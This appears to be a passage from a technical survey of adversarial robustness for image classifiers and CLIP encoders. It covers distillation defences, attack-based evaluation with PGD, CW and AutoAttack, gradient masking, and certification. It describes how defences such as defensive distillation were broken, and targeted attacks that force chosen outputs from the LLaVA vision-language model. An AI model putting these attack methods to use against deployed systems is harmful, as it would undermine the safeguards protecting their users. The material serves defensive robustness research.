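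It is less clear how much the joint training helps. On CIFAR-100, BGAT scored 67.72% clean and 30.20% under PGD, while LBGAT scored 66.29% and 34.30%. But BGAT's guide was a pair of large networks and LBGAT's was a ResNet-18, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. Cui and colleagues also tested BGAT only with PGD. The evidence for leaving out the label term is stronger. Adding cross-entropy to the robust network's loss on CIFAR-10 lowered PGD accuracy from 57.55% to 55.50% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

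### KDIGA: copying the teacher's gradients

Iterative self-distillation is more ambitious, because it uses neither a robust teacher nor attacked images. It builds on the penalty that Shao and colleagues added to plain distillation in 2021, which they call knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment, or KDIGA:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(s(x),y\big) + \lambda_2 T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t^T(x)\,\|\,s^T(x)\big) + \lambda_3\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(s(x),y)-\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(t(x),y)\big\|_2$$

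The last term compares how the two networks' losses change with each pixel. In a later version of the work, Shao, Yi and colleagues, in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Improves in Knowledge Distillation?*, repeat the process:

1. Train a network on clean images and labels.
2. Add dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to a copy's last layer.
3. Fine-tune the copy with the KDIGA loss, using the original as its teacher.
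4. Make the result the next teacher and return to step 2.

The results for a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 look remarkable. PGD here has 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.82 | 0.00 |
| Round 1 | 92.68 | 32.98 |
| Round 3 | 94.08 | 45.76 |
| Round 6 | 94.43 | 50.77 |
| Adversarial training | 80.50 | 46.90 |

From these numbers, Shao and colleagues claim better clean accuracy and better robustness than adversarial training. However, they report in an appendix that robustness from KDIGA and self-distillation holds only against attacks like PGD, and that the networks are still vulnerable to AutoAttack. They give no AutoAttack figure for the self-distilled networks. To address the vulnerability, they added a single-step attack to training, which is a form of adversarial training, so their claim to beat adversarial training without using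 it fails. Their one CIFAR-10 result with this addition also used a robust teacher, and reached 75.54% clean accuracy and 41.00% under AutoAttack after 15 epochs.

There was already some reason to doubt the PGD results. A single KDIGA pass from a robust TRADES teacher produced a student with 25.35% robust accuracy, while the first round from a teacher with 0% robust accuracy produced one with 32.98%. The loss does not reward gradients smaller than the teacher's, and a student that starts with the teacher's weights already matches its gradients before training, apart from the effect of dropout.

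One possible explanation is that the penalty compares loss gradients, which shrink as a network becomes confident. With two classes, the loss gradient is the slope of the score difference multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct class. At a probability of 0.999, a slope of 50 gives a loss gradient of only 0.05. An attack that follows the cross-entropy loss can therefore have little gradient to follow even when the network's scores are steep. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses a loss whose gradient does not shrink in this way, and another that needs no gradients.

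### What the robustness proof assumes

Shao and colleagues also prove that a perfect KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher. A network counts as ε-robust if no change within ε to any image in the dataset alters its answer. If the first teacher is vulnerable, this guarantee doesn't ensure that the student has any useful robustness. The proof also can't explain how self-distillation would create robustness that the first teacher lacked.

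The proof has problems even with a robust teacher. It defines a perfect student as one whose loss, including the cross-entropy, is exactly zero. Such a student must assign a probability of exactly 1 to the correct class. The loss gradient is then zero whatever the slopes are, so the alignment term gives no information about them. The proof then assumes that the probabilities differ from the label, which contradicts its definition of a perfect student.

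Without the condition, the result fails when there are more than two classes. Suppose teacher and student both give cat, dog and frog probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a picture of a cat. The teacher's scores do not depend on a certain input value. In the student, raising that value raises the "dog" score at a rate of 50, lowers the "frog" score at a rate of 150 and leaves the "cat" score unchanged. The student's loss gradient is 0.3 × 50 − 0.1 × 150, or zero, the same as the teacher's. But raising the value by 8/255 raises the "dog" score by 1.57, more than the 0.69 by which "cat" was ahead, so the student changes its answer and the teacher does not. Matching the loss gradient constrains only a weighted sum of the rates at which the class scores change, so the individual rates can still differ from the teacher's.

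The proof also assumes that both networks are exactly linear within the perturbation budget. Shao and colleagues measured the error of a linear approximation to a KDIGA student's loss at 8/255 and found it was 4.9. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so this error is far too large to ignore.

Gradient alignment provides a little real robustness. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 taught by an undefended vision transformer scored 25.0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.003, compared with 0.4% for a ResNet-18 trained on labels alone and 6.0% for the teacher. Clean accuracy fell from 68.7% to 60.0%. At a budget of 0.01, still below the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, the student scored 0.7%. The alignment term seems to smooth the network slightly, so it is a useful addition to training on attacked images but cannot replace it.

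### FARE: a robust copy of the same encoder

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) starts from CLIP, a large pretrained model with an image encoder and a text encoder. The encoders were trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to produce similar vectors, called embeddings, for a picture and its matching caption. CLIP can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot) by comparing a picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat". Many models that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder to process them.

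FARE makes a copy φ of the original image encoder φ₀ and fine-tunes it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE fine-tunes a copy of CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. For each clean image, ten PGD steps search for an altered version whose embedding in the copy is as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. Training then brings the two embeddings together. The original encoder processes only clean images, so its adversarial weakness cannot affect the training target. FARE resembles RSLAD but matches embeddings instead of soft labels. It needs no labels, and two epochs on ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

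Keeping embeddings close also protects zero-shot classification. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and any text changes by at most twice the distance the image's embedding moves, divided by the embedding's length. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1.

The baseline, TeCoA, fine-tunes the encoder on attacked images using ImageNet's class labels. The table gives accuracy under the first two attacks of AutoAttack, each run for 100 steps. The zero-shot columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

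| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet clean / 4/255 (%) | Zero-shot clean (%) | Zero-shot 2/255 (%) | Zero-shot 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 / 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 / 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 / 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 / 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

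At a training budget of 4/255, FARE has 6.9 points more zero-shot clean accuracy than TeCoA and about the same robustness at 4/255. LBGAT likewise has higher clean accuracy than TRADES and similar robustness. In both FARE and LBGAT, the clean network mainly helps preserve accuracy, while the robustness comes from training on attacked images. On ImageNet, where TeCoA was trained with labels, it is better than FARE on both measures.

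FARE still lowers zero-shot accuracy by 6 to 12 points on average, and the effect varies widely across datasets. With the larger training budget, accuracy on the Caltech object dataset rises slightly, from 83.3% to 84.7%, while CIFAR-10 falls from 95.2% to 77.7%. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, falls from 62.6% to 18.3%. Anyone adopting a fine-tuned encoder should test it on images from the intended use, because the average could hide a large drop on those images.

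Schlarmann and colleagues also put the new encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of the model. They then ran targeted attacks of 10,000 steps at 4/255, trying to make the model produce one of six chosen outputs, with 25 images for each output. All 150 attacks succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with FARE trained at 4/255. But it is easier to prevent a specific output than to keep answers correct, and with the same FARE encoder, the model's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 65.0 to 26.3 under ordinary attacks at 4/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) likewise describes FARE's overall robustness as limited, especially against stronger attacks on such models.

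### More data, or a different teacher

FARE's successors have changed the training data, the source of the targets, and the use of text. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model on attacked images from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing one. Their model, ΔCLIP, processed about 5.8 billion training samples, compared with roughly 2.6 million for FARE, and took about a week to train on a TPU v4-512 pod. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at 4/255, the latter measured on 1,000 images per dataset.

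| Dataset | Original CLIP, clean (%) | FARE (%) | ΔCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 95.1 / 68.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |

ΔCLIP loses little or no clean accuracy on the first three datasets and is far more robust than FARE. The comparison exaggerates the effect of training from the start, because ΔCLIP is also larger and uses higher-resolution inputs, different data and an additional captioning loss. Wang and colleagues think FARE and TeCoA overfit to ImageNet, which fits the large differences on other datasets. On EuroSAT, however, even ΔCLIP loses much of its accuracy and is less robust than FARE.

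An alternative that needs less compute uses a second undefended CLIP as the teacher. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, noticed that images altered to fool one CLIP architecture often fail to fool another. They attack the student and train it to match the teacher's output on the attacked images. This alone lowers zero-shot accuracy, so they start with a gentler stage that uses the teacher's output on the clean image as the target. Later, they mix weights from that stage back in at every epoch.

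The averages below cover 16 datasets at a perturbation budget of only 1/255. PMG, an earlier method, also uses the original CLIP to preserve accuracy during adversarial fine-tuning.

| Model | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | Two AutoAttack attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.88 | 17.38 | 1.74 |
| PMG | 55.18 | 29.95 | 5.58 |
| Proxy teacher | 57.75 | 35.16 | 11.43 |

The method loses only 2.1 points of clean accuracy, but about two thirds of its apparent robustness disappears under the stronger attacks. Calling the teacher robust is also misleading, because it resists attacks made for another network, as PeerAiD's peer did, but would presumably fail a direct attack. The teacher's labels might get worse as the student improves, which Zhu and colleagues found happens with fixed teachers.

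When Fu and colleagues replaced the undefended teacher with an adversarially fine-tuned one, the student's robust accuracy was lower on nine of ten datasets. They attribute this to overfitting. A robust teacher specialised in a small dataset can therefore be worse than a vulnerable one with broad knowledge.

Other successors reintroduce text into training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that FARE's label-free loss is suboptimal because practical attacks are guided by text, and that fine-tuning on class labels alone overfits. FARE treats all directions in embedding space alike, but only some move an image closer to the wrong caption. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) aligns images and text at several levels of a class hierarchy, which gives the model safety margins of several sizes. *Learning Robust Vision-Language Models from Natural Latent Spaces*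 (Wang, Ding and Mahanti, 2025) builds on adversarial prompt tuning, which usually trains a few added prompt vectors and leaves the encoders unchanged.

### A weak teacher for a strong model

In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supplies the training targets for a stronger one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SuperAlignment*, extended this approach from ordinary accuracy to robustness in vision-language models. They argue that the standard procedure fails to transfer robustness because it contains no adversarial examples. Their method, which needs no labels, adds adversarial examples, reweights the training signal and refines the weak model's guidance to limit the harm from its mistakes. The stronger model does not start out robust, unlike the teacher that CARD refines.

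Shao and colleagues used KDIGA to fine-tune a pretrained vision transformer with 77.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 63.1% clean accuracy as the teacher. The transformer kept its clean accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.0% to 32.6% at a perturbation budget of 0.003. At 0.01, it scored only 1.1%, compared with the teacher's 30.0%. The transformer therefore gained little of the teacher's robustness at the larger budget, which supports Dong and colleagues' case for including attacked images.

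### Fine-tuning a copy or training a new student

As in the small-image experiments, a vulnerable network can supply good targets for a large pretrained model if it receives clean images while the student receives attacked ones. The size of the effect is harder to generalize because the test conditions differ. Cui and colleagues reduced even Tiny ImageNet's pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow changes of 8/255, while the CLIP results above use 1/255 to 4/255. A pretrained model also has to keep working on classes missing from the fine-tuning data, which tests on CIFAR-10 cannot measure.

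Fine-tuning a copy is better when the accurate network is expensive to retrain and other components depend on its embeddings. FARE suits this case, and a training budget of 2/255 is reasonable if losing 12 points of zero-shot accuracy would be too much. If the encoder will serve one labelled task, supervised fine-tuning will probably work better, as TeCoA's ImageNet results suggest. Adversarial training from scratch makes sense for an organisation that already plans to pretrain a model.

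A new student is necessary when the deployed network must be smaller or have a different architecture. On small datasets, LBGAT is a good starting point if clean accuracy matters, but its main tests used a smaller clean network to guide a large robust one, so they don't show that it compresses networks well. For a small student, it may be better to fine-tune a robust copy of the large network first and use that copy as the teacher. This would combine FARE's low training compute with the stronger distillation methods, but the student could inherit the copy's losses in zero-shot accuracy, and the copy would need the same entropy check as any other robust teacher.

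## Testing the student with adaptive attacks

A weak attack can give a fragile student a high robust accuracy. The classic example is defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* introduced. The teacher and student share an architecture and train at a high temperature, and the student then runs at a temperature of 1. On one network, this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients the attack relied on by a factor of 10³⁰.

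The change in temperature shrank the gradients. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every raw score by 100, so the student learns scores about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of a network's scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

Suppose an ordinary network scores BMW, garbage truck and carrot at 10, 4 and 0, and a defensively distilled one scores them at 1,000, 400 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the distilled network gives "garbage truck" a probability of about 10⁻²⁶⁰. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so an attack can't use it to find which way to change the image. But multiplying every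 score by 100 doesn't change the network's answer to any image, so the same adversarial examples still fool it.

### How Carlini and Wagner defeated it

The original tests used an attack that switches a few pixels fully on or off. It succeeded on 0.45% of images against a network distilled at a temperature of 100. Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by 100 before computing the gradient, made two small changes to how the attack chooses pixels, and raised the success rate to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network. This comparison gives no sign that distillation helped, though Carlini and Wagner noted that it was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

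A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a more general attack that works directly on the raw scores. To make the network answer with a target class t, it searches for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is a margin loss, which measures how far the target class's score is behind the highest score among the other classes. When κ is zero, the attack stops trying to raise the target's score relative to the others once the target is ahead. A larger κ makes it continue until the target leads by κ, which produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack searches for a suitable value.

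This attack succeeded on every image against defensively distilled networks. On CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen targets, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.023 of the brightness range, compared with 0.013 for an undefended network. Distillation may have made the attack slightly harder, but 0.023 is about 6/255, which is below the 8/255 limit commonly used in later work. High-confidence adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one, so an attacker could have succeeded without using the distilled network's gradients.

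Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argued that an even simpler attack is enough if it has a target. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's raw score is the class's probability minus its label, which is 1 for the class used in the loss and 0 for the others. An untargeted attack uses the true class, so when that class's probability is near 1, the gradient is close to 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack uses the wrong class that the attacker wants the network to choose. That class's probability is near 0, so the gradient is close to 0 − 1 = −1, where it is strongest.

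In Katzir and Elovici's tests on pairs of handwritten digits, a targeted version of the single-step attack defeated a network distilled at a temperature of 30. Carlini and Wagner had reported that single-step attacks failed, so the result may depend on the software, since code that rounds the target's probability to zero before taking its logarithm could lose the gradient. Adversarial training makes targeted attacks harder without removing the gradients that training needs, so Katzir and Elovici went too far in concluding that blocking such attacks would require a network to lose its ability to learn.

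A follow-up paper on the defence, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), accepted that attackers could now evade the original version and proposed a variant.

### Signs of gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist close to the input. Defensive distillation makes the gradients tiny, but other defences mask them in different ways. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, small changes to the input then cause large jumps in the network's predictions, so an attacker can learn little about nearby points from the gradient at one point.

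Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- **Attacks without gradients do better.** A white-box attacker can use any image that a black-box attacker finds, so a properly run white-box test should never give a higher robust accuracy than a black-box one.
- **One step does better than many.** PGD can correct its direction after each step, so it should fool more images than FGSM.
- **A larger budget makes little difference.** With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture a uniform grey, which leaves nothing to recognise. Accuracy should fall to chance or below well before then. The network of Xue and colleagues that still scored 70% at 32/255 fails this check.
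- **Rescaling the scores changes the result.** Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change the network's answers, so it should not change its measured robustness.
- **The choice of loss matters a great deal.** If a margin loss fools far more images than cross-entropy, the cross-entropy gradients are probably misleading.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence before and after rescaling its scores. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

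Passing these checks does not prove that a network is robust. They can only show that an attack failed for the wrong reason.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without tuning anything by hand. It runs four attacks on each image.

| Attack | How it searches | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with a step size that adjusts itself | 100 steps |
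| Targeted APGD | The same, with a margin loss towards one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square | Random changes to square patches, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD, or Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget to explore. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point so far.

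Its margin loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 10, 4 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −6/10, or −0.6. With scores of 1,000, 400 and 0, it is −600/1,000, which is still −0.6. The larger scores that protected defensive distillation therefore have no effect on this loss. (The targeted version uses a slightly different denominator.)

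The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. Across 43 published defences, average robust accuracy under the best version of PGD with a fixed step size was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. Adapting the step size with APGD lowered these averages only to 54.00% and 49.46%, and APGD with the DLR loss gave 48.53%.

Using several attacks helps because they fail on different images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. Suppose one attack fools the network only on the first of two images, and another only on the second. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 0%.

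Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 networks it was more than 10 points lower. Even so, they presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

Most of AutoAttack's computation goes to repeating its search for nine target classes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, got similar results from one untargeted search. Their attack uses cross-entropy to find a starting point and then switches to DLR. In the strongest version, the first few DLR steps also steer away from the class that the network ranks tenth.

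One robust WideResNet-28-10 had 70.28% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 68.23% under APGD with DLR. Its accuracy was 67.44% under the new attack, which took 275 seconds, and 67.29% under targeted APGD, which took 1,938 seconds. The results of these last two attacks differed by less than one point on every network tested, so the new attack is accurate enough for comparing checkpoints during development. But many distillation methods also differ by less than a point, so the final test should still use the targeted attacks.

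### Why a fixed suite is not an adaptive attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. The attacker is restricted only by the threat model, such as a perturbation budget of 8/255. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can design a new attack against the changed version.

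AutoAttack adjusts its step size for each image, but it does not adapt its strategy to the defence being tested. The supplement to *CIARD* describes AutoAttack as testing robustness under "strong, adaptive threat models", which is misleading because Croce and Hein chose its fixed set of attacks in 2020.

Attempting an adaptive attack is not always enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with some adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, and most were close to ordinary gradient descent with a better loss.

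A good loss also has to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Cross-entropy with the true label isn't always consistent. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. Probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) give a loss of 0.92, and the network is right. Probabilities of (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) give a lower loss of 0.80, but the network is wrong. A margin loss correctly gives the second output the higher value.

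The paper's main conclusion was that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. AI agents have since made this less certain. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark from Carlini and colleagues, tests whether an agent can break published image-classifier defences on its own. In the original results, one agent broke 75% of a set of simplified defences, but none broke more than 21% of the real ones. Those agents used models from early 2025 or before, so current agents can probably do better. An agent that reads a paper and designs a new loss is doing the analysis that a fixed suite leaves out. But an agent's failure to break a defence, like a person's, does not prove that the defence is sound.

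Distilled students are easier to test than many of the 13 broken defences. Several of those defences added unusual components, such as input transformations or detectors, that interfered with standard attacks. CIARD uses its teachers and push loss only during training. The resulting student is an ordinary ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2, so AutoAttack can target the entire defence.

Training alone can still mask gradients. It did so in defensive distillation, and probably in the self-distilled networks of Shao and colleagues, which resisted PGD but not AutoAttack. For CIARD, however, AutoAttack should already catch the most common problems, and a well-designed adaptive attack would more likely lower its robust accuracy slightly than reduce it to zero.

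### CIARD's student under successive attacks

The table gives the results that *CIARD* reports for its ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, from the weakest attack to the strongest. All the attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.87 |
| Square, 100 queries | 80.03 |
| PGD images made on the robust teacher | 66.28 |
| CW images made on the robust teacher | 64.79 |
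| FGSM, 1 step | 61.88 |
| PGD, TRADES variant, 20 steps | 54.46 |
| PGD, Mądry variant, 20 steps | 51.70 |
| CW, 30 steps | 50.61 |
| AutoAttack | 48.88 |

The Square result shows only that the student usually withstands an attacker limited to 100 queries, whereas AutoAttack's version of Square makes 5,000. The 80.03% figure is therefore useful for judging a service that blocks users after 100 attempts, but it is very weak evidence of the student's robustness in general.

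The next two results measure how well attacks transfer from the robust teacher to the student, which matters when an attacker has a copy of the teacher but not the student. An attacker with the student's weights does much better, as expected if the student's gradients are useful for attacks.

FGSM is mainly a point of comparison for PGD. The Mądry variant of PGD succeeds on 1,018 more of the 10,000 test images than FGSM does. Taking more steps therefore helps, which is another sign that the gradients point in useful directions.

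The two PGD results differ by 2.76 points, although *CIARD* reports the same number and size of steps for both. The difference must come from something else, such as the starting point or the details of the code. This gap is more than five times the 0.51 points that the push loss adds in the paper's ablation, so PGD figures from different papers may not be comparable.

CW uses a margin loss and lowers accuracy by another 1.09 points. CIARD's version is a weaker test than the original attack because it runs only 30 steps in total, while Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c when they compared loss functions.

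AutoAttack gives the lowest accuracy, 48.88%, which is the best available upper bound on the student's true robust accuracy. This is 5.58 points below the accuracy under the weaker of the two PGD attacks. The gap is large enough to change how robust the student appears, but far smaller than the drop that follows when a defence depends on masked gradients. The results also pass the first two checks for masking, since white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones and PGD is stronger than FGSM. *CIARD* doesn't report any test with a larger budget or rescaled scores.

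The paper reports AutoAttack results only for CIFAR-10, so there is less evidence on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 student's accuracy is 28.05% under the Mądry variant of PGD and 24.43% under CW, which uses a margin loss. The gap is 3.62 points, compared with 1.09 on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack would probably lower accuracy further. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy is 23.95% under the same PGD variant and 19.56% under CW.

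The MobileNetV2 results have a different problem. The student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 89.51% in the tables for PGD and CW but 88.90% in the one for AutoAttack. A network's clean accuracy shouldn't depend on the attack, so either one figure is a mistake or the results come from two different checkpoints. If they do, the 46.31% under AutoAttack was measured on a different checkpoint from the one with 89.51% clean accuracy, which could be less robust.

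### A test for push-trained students

CIARD's push loss rewards the student for giving different answers from the clean teacher where that teacher is wrong, so a test should check whether it removes the student's errors or only moves them to other classes. The following procedure would do this with tools that already exist:

1. Choose one checkpoint using images from outside the training and test sets, and use it for every result, including clean accuracy.
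2. Check for masked gradients by counting zeros in the gradient, dividing the raw scores by 10, 100 and 1,000, and raising the budget until accuracy falls to chance.
3. Attack with a margin loss, using at least 100 steps and several random starting points. Keep adding steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling.
4. Attack towards each wrong class separately. For every success, record the student's new answer and the clean teacher's answer to the same image.
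5. Test images made on the clean teacher, the original robust teacher and the updated robust teacher.
6. Run the Square attack with at least 5,000 queries.
7. Count an image as correct only if the student survives every attack on it.
8. Repeat the test on students trained without the push, using several random seeds for both versions.

An untargeted margin attack usually starts by targeting the class with the second-highest score, which may not be the easiest to reach. Suppose the student scores cat, dog and frog at 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0 on a picture of a cat, and the clean teacher's usual error is "dog". The push may have made the student resistant to that error, so that an attack within the budget can reduce cat's 0.5 lead over dog by only 0.4. If a perturbation in another direction can reduce cat's 2.0 lead over frog by 2.3, the student is vulnerable, but an attack that keeps targeting "dog"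 will miss it.

AutoAttack already covers this case on CIFAR-10, because its nine targets include every wrong class. CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes, so the push could move errors into the 90 that AutoAttack doesn't target. Even on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's usual summary does not show which wrong answers the student gives. If a student trained with the push agrees with the clean teacher's errors less often than one trained without it, but both have the same robust accuracy, the push has only moved the errors.

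In the transfer tests, a high score on the clean teacher's images is meaningful only if it is clearly higher than the score of a student trained without the push, because images made on a clean network tend to be weak against any adversarially trained one. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, was far more accurate on such images than under a white-box attack. High-confidence examples, made with a large κ, would give a harder test.

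Both versions of the robust teacher are worth using because CIARD retrains this teacher on the student's attacked images. Retraining may remove weaknesses that the teacher shared with the student, and images made to attack the retrained version would then transfer less well than those made to attack the original. The tester can also start a white-box attack from any transferred image, which may find errors that random starting points miss.

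The attack's loss doesn't need a term for the clean teacher, because the clean teacher has no part in the student's answer at test time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* advises against adding terms to the loss unless they are necessary. Knowing about the push is more useful for choosing which classes to target and which results to compare.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for CIARD or another push-trained student. *CIARD* evaluates transfer attacks only from the robust teacher, without specifying whether that is the original or the updated version, and does not break down the student's errors by class. Its AutoAttack results also leave out students trained adversarially without a teacher. That baseline matters because *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust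 than adversarial training alone.

### What a certificate adds

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robustness. If an attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed. Certification gives a lower bound, because a program called a verifier proves that no change within the budget can alter the network's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof, so

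$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

For each wrong class i, the verifier minimizes z_y − z_i over all allowed images. If the minimum is positive for every wrong class, no allowed image is misclassified. Finding the exact minimum can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so verifiers often compute a lower bound instead.

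Interval bound propagation, the fastest method, passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single number. Its bounds can be very loose. Suppose an input x can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, two units each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Slower verifiers split the problem into smaller cases until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out.

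Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are very hard to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained one on CIFAR-10 that scored 41.62% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The verifier certified none of the 500 test images it tried, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. At 2/255, a similar network scored 73.26% under AutoAttack but had a certified accuracy of only 1.2%. The other images weren't necessarily vulnerable; the verifier couldn't determine whether they were.

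CIARD also trains its student on attacked images but does nothing to make the student easier to verify, so a verifier would probably certify almost none of the student's answers at 8/255. For now, 48.88% is an upper bound on the student's robust accuracy, and there is no useful lower bound.

### Certified students need robust teachers too

Certified training makes verification easier by including the bounds in the loss. CC-IBP, one of the best methods, mixes the student's scores on an attacked image with the worst scores that interval bound propagation allows. The resulting networks are practical to verify but have lower clean accuracy. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds an adversarially trained teacher to recover some of the lost accuracy.

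CC-Dist compares features from just before the final layer. Let F be the student's features and F′ the teacher's. For each feature i, the method moves from the student's value on the attacked image a fraction α of the way to the lower and upper limits from interval bound propagation. This gives a range from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, and the distillation loss is

$$\sum_i \max\Big\{\big(L_i - F'_i(x)\big)^2,\; \big(U_i - F'_i(x)\big)^2\Big\}$$

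Suppose a feature is 0.5 in the teacher and 0.6 in the student on the attacked image, with limits of 0.1 and 1.2. If α is 0.1, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.66. The upper end is further from 0.5, so the loss is 0.16², or about 0.026. Training reduces the loss by moving the student's feature towards the teacher's and by narrowing the range. The teacher is given only the clean image, as in RSLAD.

The table gives averages over six training runs. The teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture, so these results do not test compression.

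| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
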